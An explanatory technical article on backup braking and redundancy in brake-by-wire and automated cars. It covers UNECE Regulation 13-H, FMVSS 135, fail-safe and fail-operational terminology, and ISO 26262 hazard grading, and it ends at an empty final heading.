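# Backup braking and redundancy in electronically controlled and automated cars

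## How electronic brakes work and why they need a backup

A car's service brake is the one drivers use for normal braking, and it acts on all the wheels. For most of the car's history, the driver's foot controlled this brake and supplied part of its force through a rod and a sealed column of fluid. In many cars now on sale, an electric motor or pump supplies most or all of the force, and a computer sets the amount. In a brake-by-wire system, the pedal or the computer sends an electrical request to a powered actuator, which applies the brakes. Motors, computers and batteries fail in ways that a steel rod does not, so these cars need a backup brake, meaning any second means of stopping. An automated car needs one even more, because there may be nobody aboard to press the pedal harder if the service brake fails.

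Almost all cars still use brake fluid. Conventional hydraulic brakes and electrohydraulic brakes (in which an electrically driven pump or piston presses the fluid) together made up more than 99% of the brake systems fitted in 2025, according to S&P Global's *Brake-by-wire solutions* (2026), and electrohydraulic brakes are catching up with conventional ones. Brakes without fluid are only starting to appear in production cars.

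### From the pedal to the wheel

*UN Regulation No 13-H* (2023), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), contains braking rules that many countries outside North America apply to passenger cars. It divides braking equipment into a control, a transmission and the brake itself. In a conventional car, the control is the pedal. The brake is the part that produces the slowing force, usually a caliper that squeezes two pads against a disc turning with the wheel. The transmission is everything between the pedal and the brake.

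The brake pedal is a lever that pushes a rod into the booster, a wide drum divided by a flexible wall. The engine keeps a partial vacuum on both sides of the wall. When the driver presses the pedal, the rod opens a valve that lets outside air into one side, and the pressure difference adds to the driver's force. The combined force pushes two pistons, one behind the other in the master cylinder, which press fluid into two separate circuits. Each circuit serves two wheels, often a front wheel and the diagonally opposite rear wheel. At each wheel, the fluid pushes a piston in the caliper, which presses the pads against the disc.

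An example with illustrative round numbers shows how much the booster contributes. Suppose the driver presses the pedal with 200 newtons (N), roughly the weight of a 20 kg sack. The pedal's leverage multiplies this by four, to 800 N, and the booster multiplies it by five, to 4,000 N. This force on a master-cylinder piston of 4 cm² produces a pressure of 100 bar, which makes a caliper piston of 25 cm² clamp the disc with 25,000 N. If the booster fails, the same push produces only 20 bar and 5,000 N. The car still slows, but the driver has to push five times as hard to get the same braking.

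Conventional hydraulic brakes have some built-in backup. If the booster fails, the driver can still brake using leg strength alone. If a hose bursts, the pedal sinks further than usual, but the intact circuit still brakes its two wheels.

### The request and the force

UNECE divides a braking system's transmission into two functions. The control transmission carries the command and controls the brakes, while the energy transmission supplies the energy they need to work. The distinction hardly matters in a plain hydraulic system, because fluid pressure both carries the command and supplies the energy.

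In electric brakes, the signal from the pedal and the power that applies the brakes can fail separately. The motor at the wheel can't apply the brake if the signal never arrives or the battery is flat. A backup has to cover both failures, because a second pedal sensor won't help if the power supply is dead, nor will a second battery if the controller has misread the pedal. UNECE counts the necessary energy reserves as part of both the signalling and power functions. A designer can easily overlook this by duplicating every wire and processor but running them all from one battery.

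### What changes when electricity does the pressing

The electric booster is the smallest change from conventional brakes. *A Study of Electro-Hydraulic Brake of Electric Automobiles and Intelligent Connected Vehicles* (2025) notes that electric cars have no engine to supply a vacuum, so an electric motor pushes on the master cylinder instead. These boosters keep the hydraulic connection from pedal to calipers, according to *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021), but they can also apply the brakes when no foot is on the pedal. Automatic emergency braking and automated driving depend on that ability.

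Some systems go further and disconnect the pedal from the brakes in normal operation. The driver presses against a simulator that imitates the resistance of a hydraulic pedal, while sensors measure the pedal's travel and the force on it. A controller converts these measurements into a target pressure, which an electrically powered device produces. *Research Progress and Future Prospects of Brake-by-Wire Technology for New Energy Vehicles* (2025) classifies electrohydraulic systems by how they produce this pressure. In the earlier type, which Toyota used in the Prius and Mercedes-Benz in several models, a pump charges an accumulator, a vessel that stores fluid under pressure, and valves release the fluid to the wheels. The pump runs intermittently, so the pressure fluctuates, and the accumulator can leak. Newer designs use a motor to build the pressure directly. Some manufacturers use a booster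 and a separate stability-control unit (the "two-box" layout), while others put everything, including the pedal simulator, in a single housing ("one-box").

One advantage of electronic braking is speed. In experimental timings reproduced in *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches*, an electrohydraulic brake took less than half as long as a conventional system on both intervals compared. The same review mentions cars in which a bypass valve connects the pedal directly to the friction brakes if the electronics fail, so the driver can still brake using foot pressure and hydraulic fluid.

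The electromechanical brake, or EMB, uses no brake fluid. An electric motor at the wheel turns a gear and typically a screw, which presses the pads onto the disc. The brake responds quickly and can be controlled precisely, but the only connection between the pedal and the wheel is electrical. *Research Progress and Future Prospects of Brake-by-Wire Technology for New Energy Vehicles* lists a lack of redundancy among the technology's main weaknesses, along with the difficulty of getting enough force from a motor small enough to fit and of protecting it from heat and electrical interference.

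Manufacturers have adopted the electromechanical brake (EMB) cautiously. In *Safety Concepts for future Electromechanical Brake Systems*, Schrade (2024) describes its first large-scale use as confined to the rear axle, with hydraulic brakes kept at the front, and notes that this greatly reduces the safety requirements for the EMB. The rear axle is chosen because braking shifts the car's load forward, so the front tyres can do more of the stopping. The supplier ZF announced its first major order for such a hybrid system in January 2025 (*ZF brings to market a comprehensive brake by wire portfolio*).

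Regulators have started to allow fully electric brakes. The Council of the European Union summarised a proposed change to Regulation 13-H as permitting service brakes that run only on stored electrical energy, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 13-H* gives 12 June 2025 as the date the amended rules took force. China published a standard covering electromechanical brakes (EMBs) the same year. In 第一财经's *电子机械制动加速上车，安全性仍是首要挑战* (2026), the supplier engineer Liu Furen still ranks safety as the main obstacle, because the system must be shown to work in every condition without mechanical and hydraulic backups. Liu's company partly addresses this problem in the control path with a pedal sensor that measures the same movement using both eddy currents and the Hall effect, so that a weakness in one method is less likely to spoil both readings.

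| Design | How the driver's request travels | What supplies the force | What remains if electrical power fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum booster | Rod and fluid | Foot and engine vacuum | Ordinary braking, without anti-lock control |
| Electric booster | Rod and fluid | Foot and electric motor | The foot alone, through fluid |
| Electrohydraulic, pedal decoupled | Sensors and wires | Electric pump or motor-driven piston | The foot alone, where valves reconnect the pedal |
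| Electromechanical | Sensors and wires | Electric motor at each wheel | Nothing, unless there is a second electrical supply |

The term "brake-by-wire" is used inconsistently. S&P Global reserves it for EMBs, electrohydraulic brakes with an electronic pedal, and hybrids of the two, while *Research Progress and Future Prospects of Brake-by-Wire Technology for New Energy Vehicles* also includes electric boosters whose pedal still pushes fluid. The last column of the table is therefore more useful than the marketing name for assessing a particular car.

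### Other things that can slow the car

Most modern cars contain several further devices that act on the wheels, and it is tempting to count each of them as a backup.

Anti-lock braking is the least useful as a backup. The US Code of Federal Regulations defines it as a portion of the service brake that automatically controls wheel slip. It does this mainly by reducing the pressure at a wheel that is about to lock and then restoring it, so something else must first build the pressure. Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels to keep the car pointing where the driver steers. It has its own pump, which can also brake the whole car if the main booster fails, but the pump's endurance is limited because designers generally size it for short interventions. These additions already make the conventional brake a complicated electronic product. In *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic,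 Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*, written for the US road-safety agency NHTSA, Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018) derived 198 functional safety requirements for a system with anti-lock, traction and stability control.

An electric parking brake usually clamps only the rear wheels, which carry less of the load during a stop, and it clamps them more slowly than the service brake does. Unlike the other devices, it stays on without power, because UNECE requires a purely mechanical lock to hold it. UNECE also requires that the driver can operate the parking brake while the car is moving, but manufacturers may meet this requirement by having the parking control apply the service brake. An amendment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R13-H* (2025) reflects this practice, clarifying that a stop made this way may trigger the emergency stop signal. In such a car, pulling the parking switch at speed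 operates the same service brake as the pedal. If the service brake's actuator has failed, the switch helps only if the controller then falls back on the parking motors.

Regenerative braking runs the drive motor as a generator and sends the energy to the battery. Its braking force is limited by the motor's peak torque and the charging power the battery can accept. *Research Progress and Future Prospects of Brake-by-Wire Technology for New Energy Vehicles* reports that regenerative braking switches off when the battery is below 10% or above 90% of full charge (the exact thresholds will differ between cars). A driver setting off downhill with a full battery may therefore have almost no regenerative braking. It also acts only on wheels that a motor drives. Schrade nevertheless finds that a powertrain able to brake, or a parking brake able to slow a moving car, can reduce the safety level required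 of the EMB system alone. Both work differently from the service brake, so a single design error is less likely to disable all of the car's brakes.

### The driver's muscle as a backup, and how it disappears

Secondary braking is UNECE's term for the reduced braking that must remain after one failure of the service brake. For decades, the cheapest way to provide it has been to use the force of the driver's leg. If the service brake runs entirely on stored energy, UNECE's 2023 text allows a single energy reserve as long as the driver can still achieve secondary braking by muscle. Otherwise, the manufacturer must fit at least two completely independent reserves, each with its own transmission.

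A driver pressing the pedal can also back up both the energy supply and the control of the brakes, because the leg provides the force and the driver judges how much is needed. A driver who feels the pedal go hard or sink towards the floor pushes harder, often before any warning lamp comes on.

A manufacturer can remove this backup by cutting the physical link between the pedal and the brakes. In a car with four electromechanical brakes (EMBs), for example, pressing the pedal harder only sends a higher reading to a controller that may have failed. The backup can also be lost when the hydraulics are intact. A driverless taxi built on an ordinary production car may still have a pedal, a master cylinder and two working hydraulic circuits, but if the booster fails while the driver's seat is empty, there is nobody to press the pedal.

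### Fail-safe, fail-degraded and fail-operational

Engineers do not agree on the meaning of the terms they use to describe what a system does after a fault. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2022), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, found that some authors use "fail-operational" for a system that carries on as normal, while others require only that it keep a core function going until the vehicle reaches a safe state. Their taxonomy classifies systems by whether a fault is present, whether the system is still in a safe state (one without unreasonable risk), whether it still performs its function, and how well.

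In their notation, f is a set of simultaneous faults, and o(f) is the system's operability under them. It equals 1 if the system is safe and still doing its job, 0 if it is safe but no longer working, and −1 if it is unsafe. Where o(f) = 1, they compare the available performance with the nominal performance, the performance the specification expects of a fault-free system.

A system is fail-safe for a fault f when o(f) = 0. For example, when a wheel-speed sensor breaks, the anti-lock controller switches the function off and turns on a warning lamp, and the driver still has ordinary brakes. A system is fail-degraded when o(f) = 1 but performance has dropped below nominal, as when an electric booster fails and the driver stops the car by leg force. It is fail-operational when o(f) = 1 and performance is still at least nominal. An EMB caliper with two motors would be fail-operational if either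 motor alone could produce the full specified clamping force, but fail-degraded at best if one motor could produce only part of it. A system is fail-unsafe when o(f) = −1, as when an all-EMB car loses its only power supply at speed.

Whether a brake system is called fail-safe or fail-operational depends on which parts the analyst includes and what performance the manufacturer specifies. A wheel motor that releases its pads and stops operating after a fault is fail-safe when considered by itself, but only if the other wheels can still stop the car. Nominal performance can be set below the hardware's maximum, so a manufacturer that specifies less braking can more easily call the system fail-operational.

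Each label holds only for particular faults. A brake with 20 distinct possible faults has 190 pairs of them, and more than a million combinations in all. Stolte and colleagues point out that a label given to the whole system is invalid if even one combination is not covered. The usual solution is to consider one fault at a time, as UNECE does for secondary braking. This works as long as someone notices the first fault. If there is already a latent fault, such as a backup pump that seized months ago without triggering a warning, the next failure is actually the second.

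### Who has to respond

How much a brake must do after a fault depends on who is available to deal with it. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5. Up to level 2 (partial automation), a driver always supervises and can brake at once, so the automated function may shut down. At level 3, the driver may stop watching but must take over when asked, so the brakes must keep working under computer control until then. At levels 4 and 5, the automated driving system (the hardware and software that does the whole driving task) cannot count on anyone taking over, so it must bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state, by itself. Stolte and colleagues warn that this condition is not necessarily safe, because a car could reach it as designed by stopping in a fast motorway lane.

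*Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) calls for "fail-operational" systems once the driver no longer supervises. It uses the term in a looser sense, for a system that keeps running after a failure and begins the transition to a safe state. Under the stricter definitions of Stolte and colleagues, a car that can still brake at half strength until it stops is fail-degraded, which may be enough for a single controlled stop.

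Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, sets out much the same requirement in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). Because no driver is there to feel a partial brake failure through the pedal, the automated system must detect it and keep enough control to stop safely. Waymo says it specifies redundant braking and steering actuators in its vehicles because of the failure rates it has seen in the non-redundant systems on the market.

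## What the backup brake must achieve by law

Regulation 13-H, the UN rules on passenger-car brakes, requires secondary braking, which means that if the service brake fails, the driver must still be able to stop the car in a reasonable distance by pressing the same pedal. It does not require a second brake as such. UNECE adds that the driver must be able to vary the braking force, and to brake from the seat with both hands on the wheel. A separate lever or switch can be a useful backup brake, but it does not count as secondary braking, because the driver would have to remember it and reach for it.

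The definition ends with the assumption that the service brake can have no more than one failure at a time. A manufacturer therefore has to show that the car can stop with a burst hose and that it can stop with a failed booster, but not that it can stop with both at once. Most of the other requirements follow from this assumption, and several exist to ensure that it holds. The regulation's 01 series of amendments contains the basic rules, and the 02 series extends them to brakes that run on stored electricity alone.

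### How far the car may travel

The main test of service braking and the test of secondary braking both start from 100 km/h on a level road with good grip. The engine is out of gear and the brakes are cold, which here means 65 to 100 °C. Testers run each test with the car fully loaded, then repeat it with little more than the driver aboard. The car must stop within a maximum distance and reach a minimum average deceleration. Testers average the deceleration between 80% and 10% of the starting speed, which leaves out the moment when the brakes are still building up force.

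For service braking, the distance limit in metres is 0.1v + 0.0060v², where v is the speed in km/h. At 100 km/h this gives 10 + 60 = 70 m. The first term allows for the time braking takes to build up; at that speed the car covers 10 m in 0.36 seconds. The second term is the distance needed to stop at a steady 6.43 m/s², the minimum average deceleration.

For secondary braking, UNECE lowers the minimum deceleration to 2.44 m/s². A car slowing steadily at a m/s² from v km/h needs v²/(25.92a) metres to stop, so the second term of the stopping-distance limit becomes 0.0158v². At 100 km/h, the two terms are 10 m and 158 m, so the limit is 168 m.

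| From 100 km/h | Service braking | Secondary braking |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum average deceleration | 6.43 m/s² | 2.44 m/s² |
| Maximum stopping distance | 70 m | 168 m |
| Time to stop once the brakes bite | 4.3 s | 11.4 s |
| Speed after 70 m | 0 | about 79 km/h |

The last row comes from comparing two cars at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s), one that just meets the service requirement and one that just meets the secondary requirement. Both travel 10 m before braking takes hold, and the first car stops in another 60 m. Over the same 60 m, the square of the second car's speed falls by 2 × 2.44 × 60 = 293, from 772 to 479. The second car is still moving at 21.9 m/s (79 km/h), with 62% of its original kinetic energy, and needs another 98 m to stop.

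So secondary braking is enough for a driver with a clear road ahead, but it will not prevent a collision that full braking would only just have prevented. Stopping distances are longer on a downhill slope or at a higher speed than in the test. On a 10% downhill slope, gravity cancels almost 1 m/s² of the braking, so a car that stops in 168 m on level ground would need about 274 m. From 130 km/h on level ground, the same formula gives 280 m.

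The figure also depends on how hard the driver presses the pedal. The test driver may apply anything from 65 to 500 newtons (N), and the upper limit is roughly the weight of 50 kg. In the illustrative car, a 200 N push produced 100 bar with the booster working and 20 bar without it. If 100 bar is just enough for 6.43 m/s², a 500 N push without the booster produces 50 bar and about 3.2 m/s², so the car passes. It would still pass at 380 N. But a driver who keeps pressing with the usual 200 N gets only 1.3 m/s² and needs more than 300 m to stop.

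### What has to survive a failure

UNECE's definition of failure includes a broken component, a malfunction, and a partly or fully exhausted energy reserve. The unaffected part of the service brake must still stop the car to the secondary standard. The breakage rule excludes the brakes themselves, where the friction occurs. Their boundary is clear in a hydraulic car, where the fluid line ends at the caliper, but harder to draw in an EMB, whose motor, gears and pads may share one housing.

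If the booster fails, the driver's leg and any unaffected energy reserve must provide secondary braking within the 500 N limit. A car that cannot use the driver's muscular force as a backup needs the two independent reserves described earlier.

Each reserve may brake as few as two wheels, provided that those wheels alone can reach the secondary standard of 2.44 m/s² without making the car unstable. The choice of wheels matters more than the number. In an illustrative car, 40% of the weight is on the rear axle, the centre of gravity is one-fifth as high as the wheelbase is long, and the tyres can grip with 0.8 times the load on them. Braking moves load forwards, so the rear wheels alone can manage only about 2.7 m/s², and only on the verge of locking, when the tail may swing round. The front wheels alone can manage 5.6 m/s². A diagonal pair always carries about half the weight and can manage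 3.9 m/s², though it pulls the car to one side. All three pairs exceed the standard in this calculation, but the rear pair does so only narrowly. The car must also stay within a lane 3.5 m wide, turn no more than 15° from its course, and keep its wheels from locking above 15 km/h.

The reserve is the battery or pressure vessel that holds the energy, and the source is the pump or generator that fills it. UNECE requires only one source, as long as its drive is as safe as practicable, so two batteries may share a charger. The manufacturer must then ensure that a charger fault cannot disable both batteries and that a short circuit in one cannot disable the other, because otherwise the reserves would not be independent.

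When regenerative braking forms part of the service brake, testers run the cold-brake approval tests with the battery nearly full or with regeneration removed, so that it contributes no more than the design guarantees in the worst case. They also test the car with the electric part of the braking not working, and again with it stuck at full force. The second test is needed because unwanted braking on one axle can destabilize the car as much as missing braking can. If regenerative braking disconnects, the friction brakes must supply, within one second, at least 75% of the braking force they will eventually add to compensate.

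The parking brake may share parts of its transmission with the service brake, but only if secondary braking remains available after a failure in the shared parts. When applied at 30 km/h, the parking brake has to produce a deceleration of only 1.5 m/s². At that rate, a car travelling at 100 km/h would take more than 250 m to stop.

### Parts the law treats as unbreakable

Every car has parts that cannot sensibly be duplicated. If the pedal snaps off, both circuits behind it are useless. UNECE therefore exempts certain parts from the breakage rule: the pedal and its bearing, the master cylinder and its pistons, the control valve, the linkage between them, and the cylinders and pistons at the wheels.

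The exemption covers only parts that are amply sized, easy to reach for maintenance, and at least as safe as other essential parts of the car, such as the steering linkage. Any part whose failure would leave the car below the secondary standard must also be made of metal or an equivalent material, and must not distort noticeably in normal use.

These conditions suit solid mechanical parts. An engineer can make a pedal arm three times stronger than it needs to be and inspect it for cracks, but a microprocessor, a position sensor or a line of code has no comparable margin and can fail without visible wear. The list is introduced with "such as", so it could in principle include other parts, but every item on it is mechanical. A brake-by-wire car can still have a single pedal, but the sensors that read it would have to meet the ordinary rule, so the designer needs at least two of them or some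 other route for the driver's request.

### Backups that could fail unnoticed

Latent faults, such as a seized backup pump, undermine the assumption of a single failure. UNECE addresses this by barring manufacturers from meeting the requirements with an automatic device whose failure could go unnoticed because its parts move only when the brakes have failed.

A designer can comply in two obvious ways. The first is to use the backup in everyday driving, as a conventional car does with its two hydraulic circuits. Both circuits carry pressure at every stop, so the driver or the controller will notice if one stops working. The second is to have the car operate the idle backup regularly and report the result. For example, some cars have a bypass valve that reconnects the pedal to the brakes when the electronics lose power. A valve that springs open whenever the car switches off moves every day,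 but it satisfies the rule only if something checks that it opened and that fluid can pass through it.

The car reports brake faults to the driver mainly through warning lamps. A red lamp means that the car can no longer reach the prescribed service performance, or that one of its two independent circuits has failed. A yellow lamp indicates other electrically detected defects. In general, the lamp must come on no later than the next press of the pedal and stay on while the fault lasts. If a broken wire or loose connector in the electric control path prevents the car from reaching the prescribed service performance, the red lamp must come on at once.

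The lamps also come on whenever the driver switches the car on, and the braking system must check for the specified faults while the car is stationary before it turns the lamps off. The system must store any faults that can be detected only while the car is moving and display them at the next start, so that the driver cannot clear the warning by switching the car off and on again.

Electronics can also hide a fault by correcting for it. If one caliper weakens, a controller may raise the pressure there, and the driver feels nothing until the correction reaches its limit. UNECE therefore requires the yellow lamp once the correction is large enough, for instance when the pressures on the two sides of an axle differ by more than 25% of the higher value in all but gentle braking. A single fault in the electric control path lasting less than 40 milliseconds is exempt from these requirements because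 it must have no distinguishable effect on the braking. A car at 100 km/h travels about a metre in that time.

### How much energy must be left

If the source that fills an energy reserve fails, the reserve must still hold enough energy for the driver to stop the car. Drivers usually press the brake pedal more than once during a stop, so UNECE tests reserves by counting full strokes of the pedal.

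| Situation | Demand on the reserve | What must remain |
|---|---|---|
| Energy supply fails, general rule | 4 full strokes | Secondary braking on the 5th |
| Hydraulic accumulator with no refilling | 8 full strokes | Secondary braking on the 9th |
| Supply to the electric control path fails | 20 full strokes, each 20 s on and 5 s off | The full control range of the service brake |
| First minute after switching the car off | 3 applications | Force equal to service braking |
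| After that minute, or from the 4th application | Further applications | Force equal to secondary braking |

The accumulator test starts at a pressure no higher than the level at which the pump would normally cut in to refill, so the vessel is at the low end of its working range. In the ordinary version, at least a minute must pass between strokes, which gives a leak time to show. A car is exempt from the test if the pedal alone can achieve secondary braking without stored energy.

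The low-energy warning must come on while the reserve still holds enough energy for four full brake strokes and a fifth stroke that meets the secondary braking standard. Two full strokes with the engine off must not trigger it. At full capacity, the pump must take no more than 20 seconds to replace the pressure lost in four full strokes.

For electric control, the 20 strokes take 500 seconds. Under a separate rule for a weakening battery, the manufacturer names a voltage below which the car can no longer guarantee service braking, or below which two independent circuits can no longer each deliver secondary braking. The red lamp must come on at that voltage, and the pedal must still produce secondary braking afterwards. If headlamps, heaters and other equipment draw on the same reserve, either the supply must meet their combined demand or the car must switch some of them off before the voltage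 gets that low.

### Brakes that run on electricity alone

The 20-stroke test, the switch-off test and the low-voltage rule for electric control all assume that "sufficient energy is available in the energy transmission". The tester may therefore assume there is enough power to squeeze the pads and check only the power for the signals. This is reasonable when a pressure vessel or the driver's leg does the squeezing. In a car with four EMBs, electricity powers both the signals and the squeezing, so the tests assume the supply that is most in doubt. The stroke tests for the squeezing power measure accumulators of pressurised fluid.

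The 02 series of amendments fills this gap. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a 02 series of amendments* (2024), it is meant to cover brakes that use stored electrical energy for both the control transmission and the energy transmission. The motive was efficiency, and a UNECE announcement reproduced by IEU Monitoring (2024) calls it wasteful for an electric car to turn battery power into pressurised fluid before applying the brakes. The working party on automated and connected vehicles, which drafts the braking rules, reviewed possible layouts and wrote provisions meant to make these brakes comparable in safety to hydraulic and air brakes.

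The drafting began with trucks and coaches, whose makers wanted EMBs to replace compressed air. GlobalAutoRegs' *Electrical Brake System Drafting Guidance* (2023) records that the United Kingdom proposed seven performance-based principles for rules on stored-energy brakes, and that the working party endorsed them. Performance-based rules state what the brake must do, so manufacturers can choose batteries, capacitors or something else. GlobalAutoRegs' record of the heavy-vehicle talks notes that specialists from the suppliers' association CLEPA reported to the working party on how ageing affects the electrical store.

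Ageing is the main reason a battery is a more awkward reserve than a pressure vessel. The pressure in an accumulator is a fairly direct measure of how many strokes it holds, but a battery's resting voltage is a much poorer guide to how much current it can deliver in a hard stop, particularly if the battery is old or cold. It may run the lights and dashboard well, yet its voltage may sag when four brake motors start together.

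The new rules add an energy management system, which monitors the stored energy. According to the Council of the European Union's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), the car rules copy the truck rules where appropriate, but add that this system must show its warning as each new period of use begins. This timing suits a reserve that weakens overnight or over years, because a driver who is warned before the car moves can stay parked. The older low-voltage lamp may come on at speed, when only secondary braking is left.

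The older text already contained one test at low charge, for cars whose electric service brakes draw on batteries that can only be charged from outside the car. UNECE requires testers to run the braking tests on such a car with the batteries, on average, no more than 5% above the charge at which the brake warning comes on. Designers of any electric brake would be wise to test in the same state, since a brake that stops the car in 70 m on a full battery may not do so when the charge is low.

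UNECE's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which adopts vehicle rules, considered the proposal at its session of 11 to 15 November 2024, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to document WP.29/2024/147* (2024). The amendments entered into force on 12 June 2025. The legal text is in two UNECE documents that have to be read together, WP.29/2024/147 and WP.29-194-08. The Council's summary lists the same proposal as Supplement 6 to the 01 series, which is not the title under which it was adopted.

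A first supplement to the 02 series followed and was on the agenda of the World Forum's March 2026 session. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 1 to the 02 series of amendments* (2025) lists it as adopted and gives its main purpose as letting inspectors read the values of an electrical brake transmission in real time during periodic inspections. An EMB has no fluid pressure that a mechanic could measure with a gauge, as on a hydraulic line. Without the car's own data, an inspector using a roller tester could see that a wheel brakes weakly but not whether the controller had commanded more force.

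### The American and Chinese rules

The United States applies its own standard, FMVSS 135, to cars and light vehicles of up to 3,500 kg, and manufacturers certify their own compliance instead of seeking approval.

eCFR's *Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems* distinguishes a "brake power assist unit" from a "brake power unit". The first reduces the driver's effort and lets the driver brake by muscle power alone if it fails. The second supplies all the energy, and the driver only regulates it. A vacuum booster is an assist unit. A motor-driven piston behind a pedal simulator is closer to a power unit, even if valves can reconnect the pedal.

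A "split service brake system" has two or more subsystems under one control, arranged so that a single failure in one does not impair another. The definition expressly includes an electrical failure in an electric subsystem but excludes the structural failure of a housing that two subsystems share. This exception dates from a time when the shared housing was a simple casting, the master cylinder, and it resembles the UN list of unbreakable parts. It covers more in a one-box electrohydraulic unit, whose shared housing contains far more than the master cylinder.

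American law does not require a split brake system, but a car without one must have an audible alarm and a separate flashing lamp that reads "STOP—BRAKE FAILURE" in capitals at least 6.4 mm high.

The two sets of rules differ in how they treat standby equipment. The eCFR defines a "backup system" as a part of the service brake, such as a pump, that automatically supplies energy when the primary power source fails. The UN rule on unnoticed failures restricts much the same kind of device. A manufacturer selling the same car in both markets should design for the stricter UN rule and give any standby pump a regular self-test with a warning lamp.

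The two standards have similar warning requirements. Both accept either a low fluid level or a pressure difference between the circuits as the trigger for the hydraulic warning, with a pressure threshold of 15 bar in the United States and 15.5 bar under the UN rules. The American standard also requires a warning if electrically actuated brakes lose their power source, if the battery falls below a charge level chosen by the manufacturer, or if an electric brake control circuit fails. It counts regenerative braking as part of the service brake only if the pedal activates it automatically, in every gear position including neutral, and the driver cannot switch it off. A supplement that GlobalAutoRegs dates to 2014 brought the UN rules on regenerative braking into line with the American ones.

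China's standard for passenger-car brakes, GB 21670-2025, also covers EMBs.

### What a one-failure rule leaves uncovered

The most direct gap is two faults at once. Whether it matters depends on how long the first fault goes unrepaired. Suppose each of two brake channels fails on average once in a million hours of driving. If the driver sees a warning lamp and has the first fault repaired within 10 hours, the chance that the second channel fails in the meantime is about 1 in 100,000. If the first fault stays hidden for 5,000 hours, roughly the working life of a car, the chance rises to about 1 in 200. This is why the rules on warnings and idle backups matter so much, and why a driver who ignores a red lamp for months loses much of their benefit.

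A common-cause failure is more troublesome because it is unclear whether to count it as one failure or two. For example, water can get into a connector shared by both channels, or two identical controllers can contain the same software error. The UN rules require the energy reserves and their transmissions to be completely independent, which excludes the crudest cases, such as two circuits on one fuse, but they include no road test that could prove independence. For faults in the electric control path, UNECE instead requires the manufacturer to give the testing body an analysis of possible failures and their effects, which the two must discuss and agree on. A further annex sets safety requirements for complex electronic systems. Much of the protection therefore depends on how thorough the analysis is and how rigorously the testing body questions it.

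The test conditions also leave gaps. In the test for overheated brakes, the driver brakes 15 times at 45-second intervals, after which the service brake must retain at least 75% of the prescribed performance or, failing that, reach this level with a harder push on the pedal. But the system is intact throughout that test, and testers measure secondary braking with cold brakes on a level road with good grip. A car could pass both tests and still brake poorly if a circuit failed halfway down a mountain pass. The secondary test also covers only failures that someone has anticipated, because testers have to simulate them.

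The 168 m stopping distance starts when the driver begins to press the pedal. It includes no allowance for the time the driver takes to notice that the car is not slowing as expected and decide to push harder. At 100 km/h, each second of hesitation adds 28 m. The rule also does not require the car to stop by itself after a failure. A warning lamp comes on, and the driver decides whether to keep driving.

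That division of labour no longer works when nobody is in the driver's seat. A supplement to the 01 series already adapted the rules to cars that have both an automated driving system and a manual mode. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 2 to the 02 series of amendments* sets secondary-braking requirements for automated vehicles, including those without manual controls. The working party put it forward for a vote in June 2026. FMVSS 135 still requires a foot control for the service brake, so cars without pedals needed a separate American proposal the same year.

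## Setting safety goals for the brakes

Braking law sets a minimum for a car with one fault, but designers must also decide which faults deserve the most effort. Carmakers usually do this with ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Engineers start with a hazard analysis and risk assessment, in which they list the ways a system can malfunction, place each one in a driving situation, and rate the danger. The result is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. Engineers do this before they choose the hardware, so the analysis is about what the car does, regardless of which part has failed.

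### Listing what can go wrong

Analysts find malfunctions by applying guide words such as "loss of function" or "more than intended" to everything the system is meant to do. Becker and colleagues applied seven guide words to 23 functions of a conventional hydraulic brake and obtained 171 malfunctions, of which 159 could lead to a hazard. They combined these with the results of a second method and reduced them to nine hazards for the whole car. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026), which covers driverless vehicles moving at up to 25 mph, used only four guide words and listed eight hazards. The length of the list depends a good deal on how finely the analysts divide the functions, and it matters less than whether the list includes every distinct kind of misbehaviour.

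For brakes, the main kinds are these:

| Malfunction | What the car does | ASIL given by Becker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No braking | Keeps its speed despite a request | D |
| Too little braking | Slows less than requested | D |
| Too much braking | Slows harder than requested | D |
| Unrequested braking | Slows when nobody asked | D |
| Braking on one side | Pulls or turns off course | B, or D if locked wheels stop it steering |
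| Late release | Goes on slowing after the request ends | D |

The B rating for pulling to one side is based on the assumption that the steering still works and the driver can use it to correct the car's course.

### From a driving situation to a grade

The danger of a malfunction depends on the situation in which it happens. Becker and colleagues therefore built 201 driving situations from six variables: speed, road surface, road shape, manoeuvre, traffic and pedestrians. For each combination of hazard and situation, analysts rate severity (how badly people could be hurt), exposure (how common the situation is) and controllability (whether the people involved could still avoid the harm).

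| Class | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very rare | More than 99% of drivers cope |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Under 1% of driving time | 90–99% cope |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or death | 1–10% of driving time | Fewer than 90% cope |
| 4 | (not used) | Over 10% of driving time | (not used) |

Analysts can also rate exposure by how often a situation arises, in which case class 4 means roughly every trip. The standard gives the grade in a lookup table, but *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) points out that adding the ratings gives the same answer. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower, or any rating of zero, needs only ordinary quality management. The hazard then takes the worst grade it received in any situation.

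The grade determines how much work follows. At ASIL D, for example, the standard highly recommends testing software units by deliberately injecting faults, but at A to C it only recommends this. Higher grades also bring tighter targets for random hardware failures. A hazard that could kill may get an A because it hardly ever arises, so an ASIL is not quite a measure of danger. *Risk Management Core* (2023) also observes that the grade combines the amount of risk to remove with the integrity of whatever removes it.

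### Losing the brakes on a motorway

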